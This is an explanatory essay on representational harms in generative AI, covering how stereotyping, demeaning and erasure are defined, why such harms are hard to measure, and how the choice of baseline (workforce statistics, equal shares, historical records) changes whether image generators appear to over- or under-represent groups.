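# Representational harms in generative AI: why they are hard to measure, and whether mitigation should wait until they are better understood

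## What representational harms are and why generative AI makes them prominent

Representational harm is damage that a computer system does to a social group's standing, or to its members, through how it depicts, describes or omits the group. The term entered machine learning research in 2017, when the usual examples were search engines and photo-tagging software. Generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images, audio or video in reply to a written request (a prompt), has since greatly expanded the subject, because depicting people is much of what it does.

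AI-generated pictures of doctors are a simple example. In the winter of 2024–25, Hartley and Fisher (2025), in *Seeing Is Believing?*, prompted two free image generators with "Face of a" followed by the name of each of 30 medical specialties, and sorted the 1,200 resulting pictures by hand. The prompts didn't specify the doctor's sex, yet 82% of the pictured doctors looked male, whereas 47% of the doctors the National Health Service in England had recruited to train in those specialties were men. Neither generator produced a female general practitioner. Women were, however, more common among the generated dermatologists and plastic surgeons than among the real ones. Hartley and Fisher also noticed that the generated women tended to have make-up, jewellery and prominent eyes and lips.

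No single picture of a male GP is a mistake, since many GPs are men. Any harm comes from the pictures as a whole, and from how seeing many of them shapes people's ideas about who becomes a GP. Both are hard to measure, and someone first has to decide what share of women would have been right. In *Demographic Disparities in AI-Generated Versus Search-Engine-Sourced Images of Ophthalmologists*, 69% of the generated eye doctors were men, compared with 73% of real ones in the United States. Whether that counts as biased depends on whether the pictures are meant to show the profession as it is or, on a poster for example, to tell students that it is open to them.

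One question is why representational harms are so hard to measure. Another, more practical question is whether mitigation should wait until they are well understood. Mitigation means any deliberate change that developers or users make to data, training, prompts or outputs in order to reduce a harm. Some people argue that it should wait. A fix for a poorly understood problem may fail or do damage of its own, but the pictures keep circulating in the meantime.

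### Two kinds of harm

Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach distinguished allocative from representational harms in "The Problem With Bias: Allocative Versus Representational Harms in Machine Learning", a 2017 paper for SIGCIS, a conference on the history of computing. Most later work builds on this distinction. Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, brought it to a far bigger audience that December in "The Trouble with Bias", her keynote at the Neural Information Processing Systems conference in Long Beach, California. The conference drew nearly 8,000 researchers, according to Wired's *Artificial Intelligence Seeks an Ethical Conscience*.

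An allocative harm is the unfair denial of a resource or an opportunity to members of a group. Crawford's example, as Gizmodo (2017) reported it, was a bank whose software repeatedly rejects women's mortgage applications. Representational harms, in her words, "occur when systems reinforce the subordination of some groups along the lines of identity", and they can occur even when no resource or opportunity is being allocated. A standard example is an image search for "doctor" that returns more men than women. Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, add that these harms affect a group's standing and therefore all its members. On that view, the search results can harm a woman doctor even if she never ran the search.

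Some cases involve both representational harm and the loss of an opportunity, such as a job. In 2013 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that searches for names common among Black Americans brought up advertisements containing the word "arrest" more often than searches for names common among white Americans. The association with crime is demeaning no matter who sees it. It could also lose someone a job if an employer looks up an applicant and concludes from the advertisement that they have been arrested. Crawford used the case to argue that representational harm matters even when no hiring decision is involved.

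Generated images can also affect hiring indirectly. Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, audited 27 image generators and found that faces made from prompts naming Black, Ethiopian or Nigerian people scored lowest for attractiveness on all three of their automated measures. They then asked 570 American adults to assess job applicants. Participants who saw only ordinary photographs put forward 77.4% of the real applicants for interview, while those who also saw profiles with generated faces, chosen for their attractiveness, put forward 72.5% of the same applicants. The experiment is good evidence that generated faces can affect decisions about who gets an opportunity. However, it compared real applicants as a whole, so it does not show whether the effect is worse for the groups that the generators depict least flatteringly.

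Representational harm can lead to allocative harm, and the Sweeney case shows one way this can happen. Crawford's slides, as summarised by the technology site Packt Hub, go further and put representation at the root of all allocative harm. That is probably too strong. A lender's model can reject good borrowers from one neighbourhood simply because it has few repayment records from there, without any demeaning portrayal of them.

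An accuracy gap is a difference between groups in how often a system gives the correct answer. If a face-recognition program correctly identifies 95% of the people in one group and 80% in another, the gap is 15 percentage points.

Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023) reviewed 172 papers and frameworks in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* and classed such gaps separately, as "quality-of-service" harms. But these overlap with representational harms. Crawford's examples of representational harm included camera software that mistook Asian people's open eyes for a blink. Engineers can reduce this error rate, but to the person being photographed, the error is also a message about whose face the makers had in mind.

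Representational harm takes several forms. A system stereotypes a group when it presents the members as sharing some characteristic that sets them apart from other people. Image taggers have done this by labelling female doctors "nurse". A system demeans a group when it casts the group as lower in status or less deserving of respect. The best-known example is Google Photos tagging a picture of Black people "gorillas". A system erases a group when it fails to show the group or the differences that make it distinct. Shelby and colleagues quote someone planning a lesbian wedding who was sick of searching for pictures of lesbian weddings and getting straight ones. A system over- or under-represents a group when the group appears in its outputs more or less often than it should according to a stated baseline.

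The forms overlap, and researchers do not all classify them the same way. Crawford's slides listed five types, while Shelby and colleagues list six. One of Crawford's types is "ex-nomination", a term from cultural theory for treating the dominant group as a norm that needs no name.

### Why allocation came first

For most of its history, research on algorithmic fairness focused on decisions. Engelmann and Susser (2026), in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, point out that this focus suited the systems then in use. Banks, employers, courts and hospitals were adopting software that predicted one thing about one person, such as whether a borrower would default or a defendant would reoffend, and people then acted on the prediction. Someone could lose a home or a job because of an unfair prediction.

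Allocative harms are also easier to measure than representational ones. A loan decision has a date and a yes-or-no outcome, and the bank keeps a record of it. Researchers could therefore write down criteria for fairness and test for them. Demographic parity holds when each group gets loans at the same rate. Equalised odds holds when approval rates are the same across groups among borrowers who would repay, and also among those who would default. These criteria have problems, but an engineer can compute them and train a model to satisfy them. Pictures affect attitudes gradually, over years, alongside films, textbooks and everything else that people see, and nobody keeps a record of these effects.

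Research on language software was a partial exception. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, reviewed 146 papers on bias in that field and found that 58 proposed techniques to do with stereotyping, while four proposed techniques for allocative harm. Even so, 16% of the papers gave as their motive both a representational harm and a more distant allocative one, usually an imagined effect on CV screening, and many of these relied on that effect without measuring it. Blodgett and colleagues recommended that researchers treat representational harms as harmful in their own right. Otherwise, the case for caring about a stereotype depends on a downstream effect that nobody has looked for.

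Generative AI makes representational harms more prominent because it has no single task. A credit model describes people only by their creditworthiness, but a chatbot or image generator can describe any group in whatever setting and tone the user chooses. People ask for a "traditional" wedding, a "safe" neighbourhood or a "professional" woman, and each answer implies a judgement about who fits the description. Users can also have long conversations with a chatbot playing a member of a group.

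Cost matters too. Advertisers and picture editors used to choose among photographs of real people. A generator invents people so cheaply that a company can fill its website, training materials and advertisements with them, as Alvero and colleagues note. Lecturers can use the same tool, which is why Hartley and Fisher, writing for medical teachers, wanted guidance on its use.

Engelmann and Susser say that real cases of representational harm were far less common before generative AI. This may understate how common they were in older systems, since the advertisements Sweeney studied and the Google Photos tag both came from products with enormous numbers of users. The range of possible harms does seem new. A company can block one offensive tag once it knows about it, but nobody can list in advance every way a general-purpose model might portray every group its users might ask about.

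Crawford's talk also raised an early version of the worry about acting too soon. Google had reworked its image search after critics found that "CEO" returned almost only men. Crawford asked whose idea of neutrality such a fix applies, and whether "neutral" means the world as it is today, including its history of discrimination. She did not conclude that engineers should leave their systems alone, but anyone who adjusts an output has to choose what to adjust it towards.

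### One prompt, many outputs

A generative model is a large set of numbers that a training program adjusts until the model reproduces the patterns in its data. Image generators are trained on pictures with captions, largely from the web. In the most common design, called diffusion, the program adds random noise to each picture and trains the model to remove it, using the caption as a guide. To make a new picture, the software starts with pure noise and removes it in steps until the picture fits the prompt. A language model learns from text to predict the next word or piece of a word.

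Developers then tune the model by filtering the data, collecting people's preferences between outputs and training the model towards the outputs they prefer. Any of these stages can introduce or remove a skew, and outsiders usually cannot tell which one is responsible. Alvero and colleagues, for example, found that the attractiveness of generated faces changed between releases, but could not tell whether data, tuning, filtering or design was the cause.

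A prompt such as "a photo of a surgeon" leaves most of the picture open, including the surgeon's sex, age and skin colour. Gupta and Brown (2026) explain in *Newer Is Not Fairer* that the model fills in these details using patterns it learned in training. Each run gives a different picture because the starting noise is random, unless the user fixes the "seed" that determines the noise. Language models usually involve chance as well. Suppose that, after "The doctor picked up", a model gives "his" a probability of 70% and "her" a probability of 25%. If the software draws words at random in those proportions, it will write "her" in about a quarter of the stories. If it always picks the most likely word, it will write "his" every time, which exaggerates the model's leaning.

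What a model has for a given prompt, then, is a probability distribution over possible outputs, and each user sees a few draws from it. Let $q$ be the chance that a picture of a doctor shows a woman. If the draws are independent, the chance of seeing no woman in $n$ pictures is

$$(1-q)^n.$$

With $q = 0.2$, someone who asks for four pictures gets four men about 41% of the time, so they can learn very little about the model from that result. The study of doctors used larger samples, with 1,200 pictures in all, or about forty for each specialty. A generator that drew a woman one time in ten would produce forty male GPs in a row only about 1.5% of the time, so the true share of women among the GPs drawn by those two generators was very likely below 10%.

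Auditors therefore take many samples and report shares. Gupta and Brown made 100 pictures for each occupation and model, which gives a margin of error of about ±10 percentage points when the true share is near half. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) ran four prompts, including "a person, photorealistic" and "someone, photorealistic", 400 times each on two commercial generators, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. More than 96% of the people pictured by each model looked white, but the Google model produced mostly women and the OpenAI model mostly men.

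A single demeaning output can do damage, as the Google Photos tag did, but the missing women GPs are visible only across many outputs, and that kind of pattern can change with the exact wording of the prompt. *Beyond the Prompt* (Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues, 2025) tested six image models on portraits of hospital staff, with 100 images for each wording. Three of the models drew every surgeon as a man, whatever the wording. In a fourth, FLUX.1-dev, men made up 67% of the surgeons when the prompt asked for a "corporate" portrait and 5% when it asked for a "beautiful" one. Measuring that model's share of women surgeons therefore requires choosing which prompts to count.

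## Stereotyping, demeaning and erasure: definitions and hard cases

Rough definitions of stereotyping, demeaning and erasure are good enough for the "gorillas" tag. They help less with a chatbot that praises Asian students for their diligence, or one that writes a story with a sexist villain. Counting these harms across thousands of outputs requires definitions that different people will apply in the same way.

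*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) is probably the most detailed attempt to define stereotyping, demeaning and erasure for systems that generate text. It draws on speech act theory, which goes back to the philosopher J. L. Austin and treats speaking as a way of doing things. In "Can you pass the salt?", the locution is the words in their order, and the illocution is the purpose they serve, which is to make a request. The illocutionary effect is the immediate consequence within the conversation, which is that the hearer now has something to respond to. Perlocutionary effects are whatever then happens in the world. For example, the hearer might pass the salt, or pass the pepper instead.

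Many versions of speech act theory tie the meaning of an utterance to the speaker's intention. Because Corvi and colleagues do not think language models have intentions, they tie meaning to the reader's interpretation instead. People read generated text using the same conventions they use with each other, so an output is a request or an insult if a human reader would take it as one.

### From the act to the harm

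Corvi and colleagues define a social hierarchy as a systematic ordering of people or groups that gives some more power, status, privileges, resources or opportunities than others. In their account, representational harm occurs when an output entrenches a harmful hierarchy, meaning that it makes the hierarchy more firmly established. They hold that this happens as soon as the system produces the output, because the output is one more representation of the world with the hierarchy in it. They call such immediate effects first-order and later effects second-order, such as when a reader later thinks less of a group. Changes in what people believe or feel can be of either kind, depending on when they occur.

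To entrench a hierarchy, an output must do more than mention it. It must present the ordering as right, give a reason for it, encourage people to act in line with it, or try to redraw it, for example by denying that bisexual people exist. The sentence "Gay people may experience discrimination in their professional or social circles" brings the hierarchy of sexual orientations to mind but does not support it.

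Stereotyping, demeaning and erasure are three kinds of act that cause representational harm. Corvi and colleagues define them using two comparisons from linguistic anthropology. The first concerns how similar or different people are, and the second concerns authenticity, or who passes as a real member of a group.

- A stereotyping act presents a group's members as like each other and unlike other people, and implies that the trait in question marks a genuine member. Their example is "Gay men are not very masculine."
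- A demeaning act takes power or standing away from a group by presenting it as different, without any test of who really belongs. "Obviously bisexuals are messed up" is one.
- An erasing act takes power or standing away by making a hierarchy look simpler or more uniform than it is. "There is no way that bisexuality is a real thing" removes a group from the picture altogether.

Corvi and colleagues also discuss the sentence "Women are terrible at math." A chatbot might write this in reply to a girl who has asked whether to take advanced maths. The locution is those five words in that order. The illocution is a stereotyping assertion, because it presents women as alike, sets them apart from men and makes being bad at maths part of what a real woman is like. The illocutionary effect is that the reply has stereotyped women. The first-order perlocutionary effect is entrenchment, because the reply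 offers a reason for ranking men above women. Second-order effects depend on the girl, who may drop maths, choose the advanced course out of defiance, or forget the reply.

Separating acts from effects clears up much confusion, and it also covers acts that are not statements. Corvi and colleagues divide stereotyping, demeaning and erasure into about three dozen patterns, such as treating a group like children. Examples of this pattern include calling the members "such babies", asking why they are always whining, and recommending that someone discipline them. Annotators working on FairPrism, an earlier dataset of 5,000 prompts and AI replies, often disagreed about the line "Keep your daughters locked up!" FairPrism's definitions did not clearly cover instructions.

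The authenticity test is the least reliable part. "Gay men are not very masculine" and "Obviously bisexuals are messed up" have the same grammatical form, so an annotator can tell the stereotype from the insult only by knowing which traits people treat as proof of membership. People do apply such tests in life. *An Account of Normative Stereotyping*, a philosophy paper, discusses discrimination against people who don't seem to be legitimate members of their group because they lack the expected traits. But two annotators could easily disagree about whether a given sentence implies such a test.

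Corvi and colleagues also don't count statements about individuals as stereotyping. FairPrism treats "Sally is terrible at math" as somewhat stereotyping, but they do not, because Sally might be a gorilla, a computer program or a fictional character, or might simply be bad at maths. That is sensible for one sentence. But if a model made every Sally bad at maths and every Simon good at it across a thousand generated stories, the pattern would stereotype women even though no single sentence did.

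### Three other definitions

Abbasi, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in representation*, define stereotyping with a formula. They describe each person as a point, which could be a list of test scores or other features. Stereotyping pulls the members of a group towards an exemplar, a particular member whom others take to represent the rest. If $p$ is someone's true position and $c$ is the exemplar's, the person appears at

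$$p_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,p + \alpha c.$$

The number $\alpha$ measures the degree of stereotyping, from 0, where people appear as they are, to 1, where they all look identical to the exemplar. Suppose three students have maths scores of 40, 60 and 80, and the top scorer is the exemplar. With $\alpha = 0.5$ they appear to have scores of 60, 70 and 80, so the group looks better at maths and more uniform than it is. Stereotyping can also apply to only some features. For example, people may credit a whole group with the exemplar's skill at maths but not her skill at tennis.

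A second version, which Abbasi and colleagues take from Bordalo and colleagues, deals with proportions. It exaggerates whatever is distinctive about a group $G$. For each type of person $t$, let $R(t)$ be the share of that type inside the group divided by its share outside. The perceived share is then

$$\Pr{}^{st}(t\mid G)=\frac{\Pr(t\mid G)\,R(t)^{\rho}}{\sum_{s}\Pr(s\mid G)\,R(s)^{\rho}},$$

where a larger $\rho$ means more stereotyping. If 20% of a group are accountants, against 10% of everyone else, then with $\rho = 2$ people would perceive the group as 56% accountants. A real but modest difference has turned into a majority.

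Nobody can observe the true values, so to undo the distortion, Abbasi and colleagues assume that the groups are really alike and use the majority group to estimate what the stereotyped group would look like. They accept that this assumption sometimes fails, as with the heights of women and men. The problem is worse with generated pictures, because an invented surgeon has no true position for the software to distort. The formulas also leave out demeaning and erasure.

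Katzman and colleagues developed their taxonomy for software that labels photographs. Besides stereotyping, demeaning and erasing, they list reifying, which means treating the boundaries of a social group as natural and fixed. Software that sorts every face into "man" or "woman" does this even when nobody in the photographs objects to the label. They also list a separate harm to individuals, which is being denied the chance to say for themselves which groups they belong to. Corvi and colleagues would classify both as consequences of an act, because neither is a distinct kind of act.

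Some of Katzman and colleagues' best examples involve accurate labels. Image taggers tend to label men by profession and women by appearance. Even if every label is correct, this pattern suggests that looks matter more for women. The labels "people", "walking" and "street" are also accurate for a photograph of suffragists on a march, but they erase the reason for the march. Researchers can look for such harms by searching for offensive labels, comparing how often groups receive a label, comparing accuracy across groups, changing one feature of a picture, or inspecting the model's internal workings. Each method can reveal something about each of the four harms, so the choice of method does not show which harm a researcher meant to measure.

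In *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, Chien and Danks (2024) argue that such definitions concentrate on outward signs. They locate the harm in changes to how people think and feel that may go on to injure someone. A person might consider fewer careers, suffer more stress or become more anxious about confirming a stereotype. Hostile behaviour towards a group can be evidence of such changes, but it is not the harm itself. In their example, a lender's software wrongly labels an applicant a credit risk, but she gets the loan anyway. She has lost no money, but she may think less of herself.

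This definition accounts for the person affected, whom the other definitions largely leave out. It also makes the harm depend on facts about people that cannot be determined from the output alone.

### Does a stereotype have to be false?

Philosophers have argued about what counts as stereotyping. *Stereotypes And Stereotyping* (Blum, 2004) reserves the word for false or misleading generalisations that people hold rigidly. On this definition, someone who believes that Midwesterners are unfriendly but promptly drops the belief after visiting the Midwest was mistaken, not stereotyping. A stereotyper would have overlooked the friendly Midwesterners or treated them as exceptions.

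Blum also rejects the common idea that stereotypes contain a "kernel of truth". He thinks a stereotype implies that most or nearly all of a group has the trait, and a difference in averages does not show that. One group may have a higher average income than another even if most of its members are not rich. Words such as "lazy" and "cheap" are often too vague to be plainly false, so he counts misleading generalisations as stereotypes along with false ones.

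Beeghly (2021), in *What's Wrong with Stereotypes?*, argues that a stereotype can be true. "Women are empathetic" does not mean that all women are, and it may well be accurate in a society that trains girls to be empathetic. She illustrates the stakes with *Nguyen v. INS*, a 2001 US Supreme Court case about a law that made it harder for unmarried American fathers than for unmarried American mothers to pass citizenship to children born abroad. Justice Kennedy, for the majority, thought mothers plainly had a better chance of bonding with the child, and concluded, "This is not a stereotype." Justice O'Connor replied in dissent that a stereotype may hold for most people and still be an unacceptable basis for a law.

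Beeghly defines stereotypes by their function rather than their falsity. Drawing on the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins, she describes them as controlling images or ideas, which regulate how people see and treat a group. For example, a father who tells his crying son that boys don't cry is trying to change how his son behaves, not reporting how often boys cry.

Blum and Beeghly disagree less than they seem to. Blum accepts that true comparisons between groups can lead to unfair treatment, but gives that problem another name. For generated outputs, however, Beeghly's view works better. Blum's definition requires rigidity, and a picture cannot resist counterevidence as a mind can, although it can draw on a stereotype that is already common in a culture. Because his definition also requires falsity, a company could answer a complaint about its image generator by citing employment figures,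 which are relevant but should not end the discussion. Without the falsity requirement, critics have to explain what else is wrong, and the answer may differ from case to case. Puddifoot (2026), reviewing Beeghly's later book on stereotyping, finds compelling its argument that stereotyping can be wrong in many different ways.

### Five hard cases

**A flattering stereotype.** If a chatbot describes Asian-American students as naturally good at maths, all the accounts can treat this as stereotyping. Abbasi and colleagues' formula works the same way whether or not the exemplar is admirable, and Corvi and colleagues explicitly include positive generalisations. Blum explains that such praise can do damage because it hides differences within the group, so teachers may miss the Asian-American students who are struggling. It also often brings less flattering ideas with it, such as being "nerdy".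 He still thinks a negative stereotype is worse, other things being equal.

Replacing an insult with a compliment may therefore not solve much. Devinney (2025), in *Power(ful) Associations*, discusses a test sentence about girls in which "soft" is the stereotypical answer and "determined" is the supposed opposite. Devinney argues that "determined" can suggest that girls have to make up for a lack of natural ability, and that the two words together put pressure on women to be both gentle carers and tireless achievers. That reading is debatable, since some people will find "determined" merely encouraging, but the example does show that the opposite of a stereotype is not always neutral.

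The definitions treat statistically true generalisations differently. If a chatbot correctly reports that most surgeons in a country are men, there is no distortion under Abbasi and colleagues' formula and no stereotype under Blum's definition. Corvi and colleagues could say that the sentence mentions a hierarchy without entrenching it. Chien and Danks go further and warn that removing an accurate association can do harm. If a model hides the link between low education and poor credit, people may receive loans without the support they need.

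Whether a statement stereotypes depends heavily on its wording. "Most surgeons are men" is a statistical claim, whereas "surgeons are men" can lead readers to see women surgeons as exceptions, and adding that women lack the stamina purports to explain the gap. Pictures are harder to judge because they have no equivalent of "most" or "on average".

**A villain who voices a stereotype.** In a generated story, a villain says that women are terrible at maths, and a woman engineer then proves him wrong. A program that searches for offensive sentences would flag his remark. A reader would probably take the story as criticism of the villain, and since Corvi and colleagues treat meaning as dependent on the reader, their approach should allow the annotator to judge the whole story. That judgement is still not easy, because, as they point out, a joke can also entrench a hierarchy. Some stories also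 punish the bigot but give him the most memorable lines.

Stereotyping is easier to miss when no character says anything offensive, as when a model's villains nearly always come from one ethnic group. Changing a few characters' identities may not fix this. Chien and Danks note that putting a woman criminal in a story does not remove the association between men and crime, or make the portrait of the woman realistic.

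The stereotype "children are bad drivers" treats children as alike and different from adults, but it is hard to see whom it hurts. Corvi and colleagues usually regard age as one of the hierarchies relevant to fairness, because in a just world such factors would not decide who gets power, resources or opportunities. But age should decide who gets a driving licence, so the stereotype seems to entrench nothing harmful. This answer is reasonable, but it relies on a moral judgement about driving licences rather than on any feature of the sentence. Similarly, Beeghly's example "grandparents are wise" shapes how people treat the old, mostly by encouraging respect. Stereotyping is therefore better understood as a kind of depiction that often, but not always, does harm.

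**Some omissions are not visible in any single output.** None of the forty pictures of male GPs in Hartley and Fisher's study was an act of erasure on its own. Corvi and colleagues acknowledge that their approach examines whether particular acts occur, not how outputs are distributed, and that it would need some adaptation to cover distributions. This is a serious gap for image generators, because much of the evidence about them consists of proportions. Katzman and colleagues' comparisons between groups fill this gap, as does the version of Abbasi and colleagues' formula that deals with proportions. Chien and Danks describe a milder form in a conversation about football, in which each name in ChatGPT's first answer was a fair choice, but together they left the impression that the sport's stars were men, and a user would have had to ask who was missing.

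### When is the harm complete?

These disagreements reflect a dispute about when the harm occurs. Corvi and colleagues think at least part of it has occurred once the system produces the output. Katzman and colleagues treat it as a harm to the group's standing, which does not depend on any one member's reaction. Abbasi and colleagues regard stereotypes as harms regardless of what happens next. Chien and Danks think there is no harm until someone's thoughts or feelings change.

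There is a good argument for dating the harm earlier, before anyone reacts. An insult can wrong someone who never hears it, or who has heard it so often that it no longer hurts. Blum holds that a false belief about other people can be a failure of respect even if it leads to no further damage. If harm required a measured reaction, a group that had come to accept a low opinion of itself would appear unharmed.

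But on Corvi and colleagues' account, a stereotyping output always entrenches a hierarchy, so no experiment could show that it had not done so. That makes entrenchment look more like part of the description of the act than a consequence of it, since a consequence can fail to occur, as when a request for salt produces no salt. The claim that entrenchment always occurs also fits badly with their view that meaning depends on the reader. If a safety filter deletes a demeaning reply before anyone sees it, the system has still produced the output, but it is hard to believe that the output has entrenched any hierarchy. Chien and Danks make a related complaint that earlier definitions leave it unclear whether a biased output causes inequality or only reflects it.

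Their own position has a different weakness. The effects they care about may be tiny for each person but large for a group, as when thousands of women become slightly less likely to apply for a job. They may also take years to appear, by which time nobody can trace them to a particular conversation.

The most defensible view is probably that two things can be wrong with an output. It can be disrespectful to a group, which is a moral judgement about the output and its context, and it can change people, which is a factual claim. Calling both "harm" makes it too easy to treat evidence for one as proof of the other.

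Each answer requires different measurements. If producing an output is enough to count as harm, researchers can sample outputs and have annotators classify them. This is fairly quick, and developers can do it before releasing a model. The main risk is that annotators disagree or apply a poor definition. Corvi and colleagues suggest splitting the task into smaller questions, such as which group the output targets and which pattern it follows. They expect this to reduce disagreement but did not test it with an annotation study.

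If an output is harmful only when it affects people, researchers have to study people to measure the harm. Chien and Danks suggest adapting existing psychological questionnaires, such as a four-item scale of how competent people feel, and giving them to users before and after a conversation with a chatbot. But constant surveys would annoy users and put off some more than others, and a chatbot's operator often does not know which groups its users belong to. Some effects would also take decades to study.

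In the case of the missing women GPs, an auditor who accepts the earlier date for the harm needs only a sample of pictures, a defensible comparison and an argument that the omission lowers women's standing. An auditor who agrees with Chien and Danks would also have to show the pictures to medical students and test whether fewer of the women could then imagine themselves as GPs.

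## Over- and under-representation: compared with what?

A group is over- or under-represented only relative to a baseline, which is the share of outputs that it ought to have by some standard. The simplest measure divides the group's actual share by the baseline. Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024), in *Laissez-Faire Harms*, call the result the representation ratio:

$$R=\frac{p}{p^{*}},$$

where $p$ is the group's share of the outputs and $p^{*}$ is its share in the baseline. A ratio above 1 means over-representation, and a ratio below 1 means under-representation. Shieh and colleagues applied it to the characters in short stories by five language models, with the US Census as the baseline. A group that made up 10% of Americans but 5% of the characters would have a ratio of 0.5.

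Some auditors subtract the baseline from the observed share instead of dividing by it, and report the gap in percentage points. Subtraction can make the disappearance of a small group look trivial, because a fall from 2% to nothing is a gap of only two points. Division can exaggerate small differences. If the baseline is 1%, three people in a hundred pictures give a ratio of 3, which could well be chance.

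*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) scores several groups at once using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the gaps for all the groups. The best of its models averaged about 0.31 against the US Census, so roughly 31 in every 100 pictures would have to show someone of a different race for the shares to match. The paper acknowledges that the score depends on an assumption about which distribution is desirable.

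### Ninety women in a hundred nurses

Suppose a model shows women in 90 of 100 images of nurses. Women made up 87.3% of registered nurses in the United States in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*. Compared with that figure, the ratio for women is 90 divided by 87.3, or about 1.03, so the images look accurate. If the comparison is instead an equal split between women and men, the ratio is 90 divided by 50, or 1.8, and women appear nearly twice as often as they should.

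Men are 10% of the pictures and 12.7% of the workforce, a ratio of 0.79. The same 2.7-point gap therefore makes men look under-represented by a fifth while women look about right. But with only 100 pictures, the margin of error is about six points either way. The workforce figure is well inside that range, and equal shares are far outside it.

The relevant workforce also depends on the country. The Nursing and Midwifery Council, which keeps the UK's register of nurses, midwives and nursing associates, recorded 87.2% women and 11.3% men among those living in England in March 2026. Its figures for Scotland were 89.7% and 8.8%. (The rest described themselves in another way or preferred not to say.) The table adds a target of 70% women, which a developer might choose to show a higher share of men than nursing has.

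| Baseline | Women in baseline | Ratio for women | Ratio for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| US registered nurses, 2025 | 87.3% | 1.03 | 0.79 |
| UK register, England, 2026 | 87.2% | 1.03 | 0.88 |
| UK register, Scotland, 2026 | 89.7% | 1.00 | 1.14 |
| Chosen target | 70% | 1.29 | 0.33 |
| Equal shares | 50% | 1.80 | 0.20 |

The same pictures slightly under-represent men when compared with England and slightly over-represent them when compared with Scotland. Neither difference is distinguishable from chance in a sample this small. The difference from equal shares is distinguishable from chance, and that result would stay the same however many pictures the auditor added.

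### Where a baseline can come from

The most obvious baseline is the real population that the prompt describes, but the auditor has to decide which population that is. Gupta and Brown compared pictures of cleaners with a workforce that was 46% female. But "cleaner" could mean a janitor or a maid, and in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2025 figures, women are 36.2% of janitors and building cleaners and 86.4% of maids and housekeeping cleaners. A model that drew women in 60% of its pictures of cleaners would over-represent them if the baseline were janitors and under-represent them if it were maids.

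Official statistics also limit which groups an auditor can count, because a group they leave out has no ratio unless someone builds a substitute. The Census had no separate category for Middle Eastern or North African people, so Shieh and colleagues approximated one from the names of people on Wikipedia, sorted by country. They expected this source to favour English-sounding names.

A workforce baseline also needs a sensible rule for classifying departures from it. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) counts a bias as "amplified" when the majority sex in an occupation has a larger share of the pictures than of the workforce, and as "reduced" when it has a smaller share. Under this rule, the 90 women nurses count as amplification. But the rule, taken literally, would also classify a model that drew only male nurses as reducing the bias.

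Equal shares require no population statistics, which is probably one reason they are popular. They do require a list of groups, and each group's share depends on how many are listed. Two sexes get 50% each, six skin types get about 17% each, and seven racial categories get about 14% each, even though some of those categories cover very few people. The list grows quickly when characteristics are combined. Jung, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models*, note that 27 characteristics can produce more than 7 billion combined groups, so checking them all would take billions of pictures.

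Jung and colleagues' own measure is the largest gap between the outputs and a reference across the groups the auditor selects. A set of 100 chief executives made up of 50 white men and 50 Black women is balanced by sex and, if the auditor's list has only two races, by race. But it contains no Black men or white women, and the measure detects this only if the auditor has included combinations of race and sex.

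The model's training data can serve as a baseline for judging whether the model made an existing skew worse. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) selected training pictures whose captions named an occupation and compared them with pictures generated by Stable Diffusion. The model seemed to amplify the skew by 12.57% on average. But captions often contain details, including the person's sex, that test prompts deliberately leave out, so the two sets of pictures were not directly comparable, and the paper does not attribute the whole difference to the model. Even a clean comparison would only help an engineer find the cause of a skew, because a model that faithfully reproduced a sexist collection of photographs would show no amplification.

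The user's request can also set the baseline. Jung and colleagues would want equal numbers of men and women for "CEO", but they would not penalise a model for leaving women out of "an image of a 2022 FIFA World Cup athlete", since the players at that tournament were men. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement of (Un)fairness for Generative AI*, separate morally arbitrary factors, which should make no difference to who gets a harm or benefit, from morally decisive ones, which justify a difference. Sex looks arbitrary when the prompt is "a nurse" and decisive when it names that tournament. Truong and colleagues accept that their framework does not settle disputes about which factors are arbitrary and which are decisive.

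*Fact-or-Fair* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes objective queries, which ask what the world is like, from subjective ones, where a model should not apply a group's statistics to an individual. It proves that accuracy and diversity trade off. For example, no set of nurse pictures can be both 87% and 50% female. But "a photo of a nurse" is hard to classify, since the user may want an illustration of the profession or just one plausible nurse for a leaflet.

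Asking users may not resolve this. In *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025), participants said they wanted diverse pictures but often gravitated towards familiar, stereotypical ones.

Finally, a developer can aim for a picture that is deliberately more equal than reality. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) argues more generally that depictions affect which futures people think are possible. It says that the futures a typical system depicts for Iranian schoolgirls and protesters leave out changes they hope for, such as an end to compulsory hijab. On this view, seeing such pictures repeatedly could discourage people from believing that change is attainable. That is a reason to depart from the status quo, but it gives developers no basis for deciding how far, such as whether sixty or seventy of every hundred nurses shown should be women.

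### A medieval king and an elf queen

Equal shares are a poor baseline for some historical prompts. The Prindle Institute (2024), an ethics centre, discusses a user who asked Google's Gemini for a medieval British king and got a historically inaccurate picture. If an auditor spread the kings equally over seven racial categories, six out of seven would be wrong. The representation ratio is also undefined for any group with no members among the real kings, because its baseline is zero and the ratio divides by the baseline. The difference in shares can still be calculated for these groups.

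Many of the Allied soldiers in the Second World War were Indian or Black American, so a model that drew only white soldiers would also misrepresent history. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) asks models for images of participants in particular historical events, so the people shown can be checked against the historical record. This works only for events with a record of who took part.

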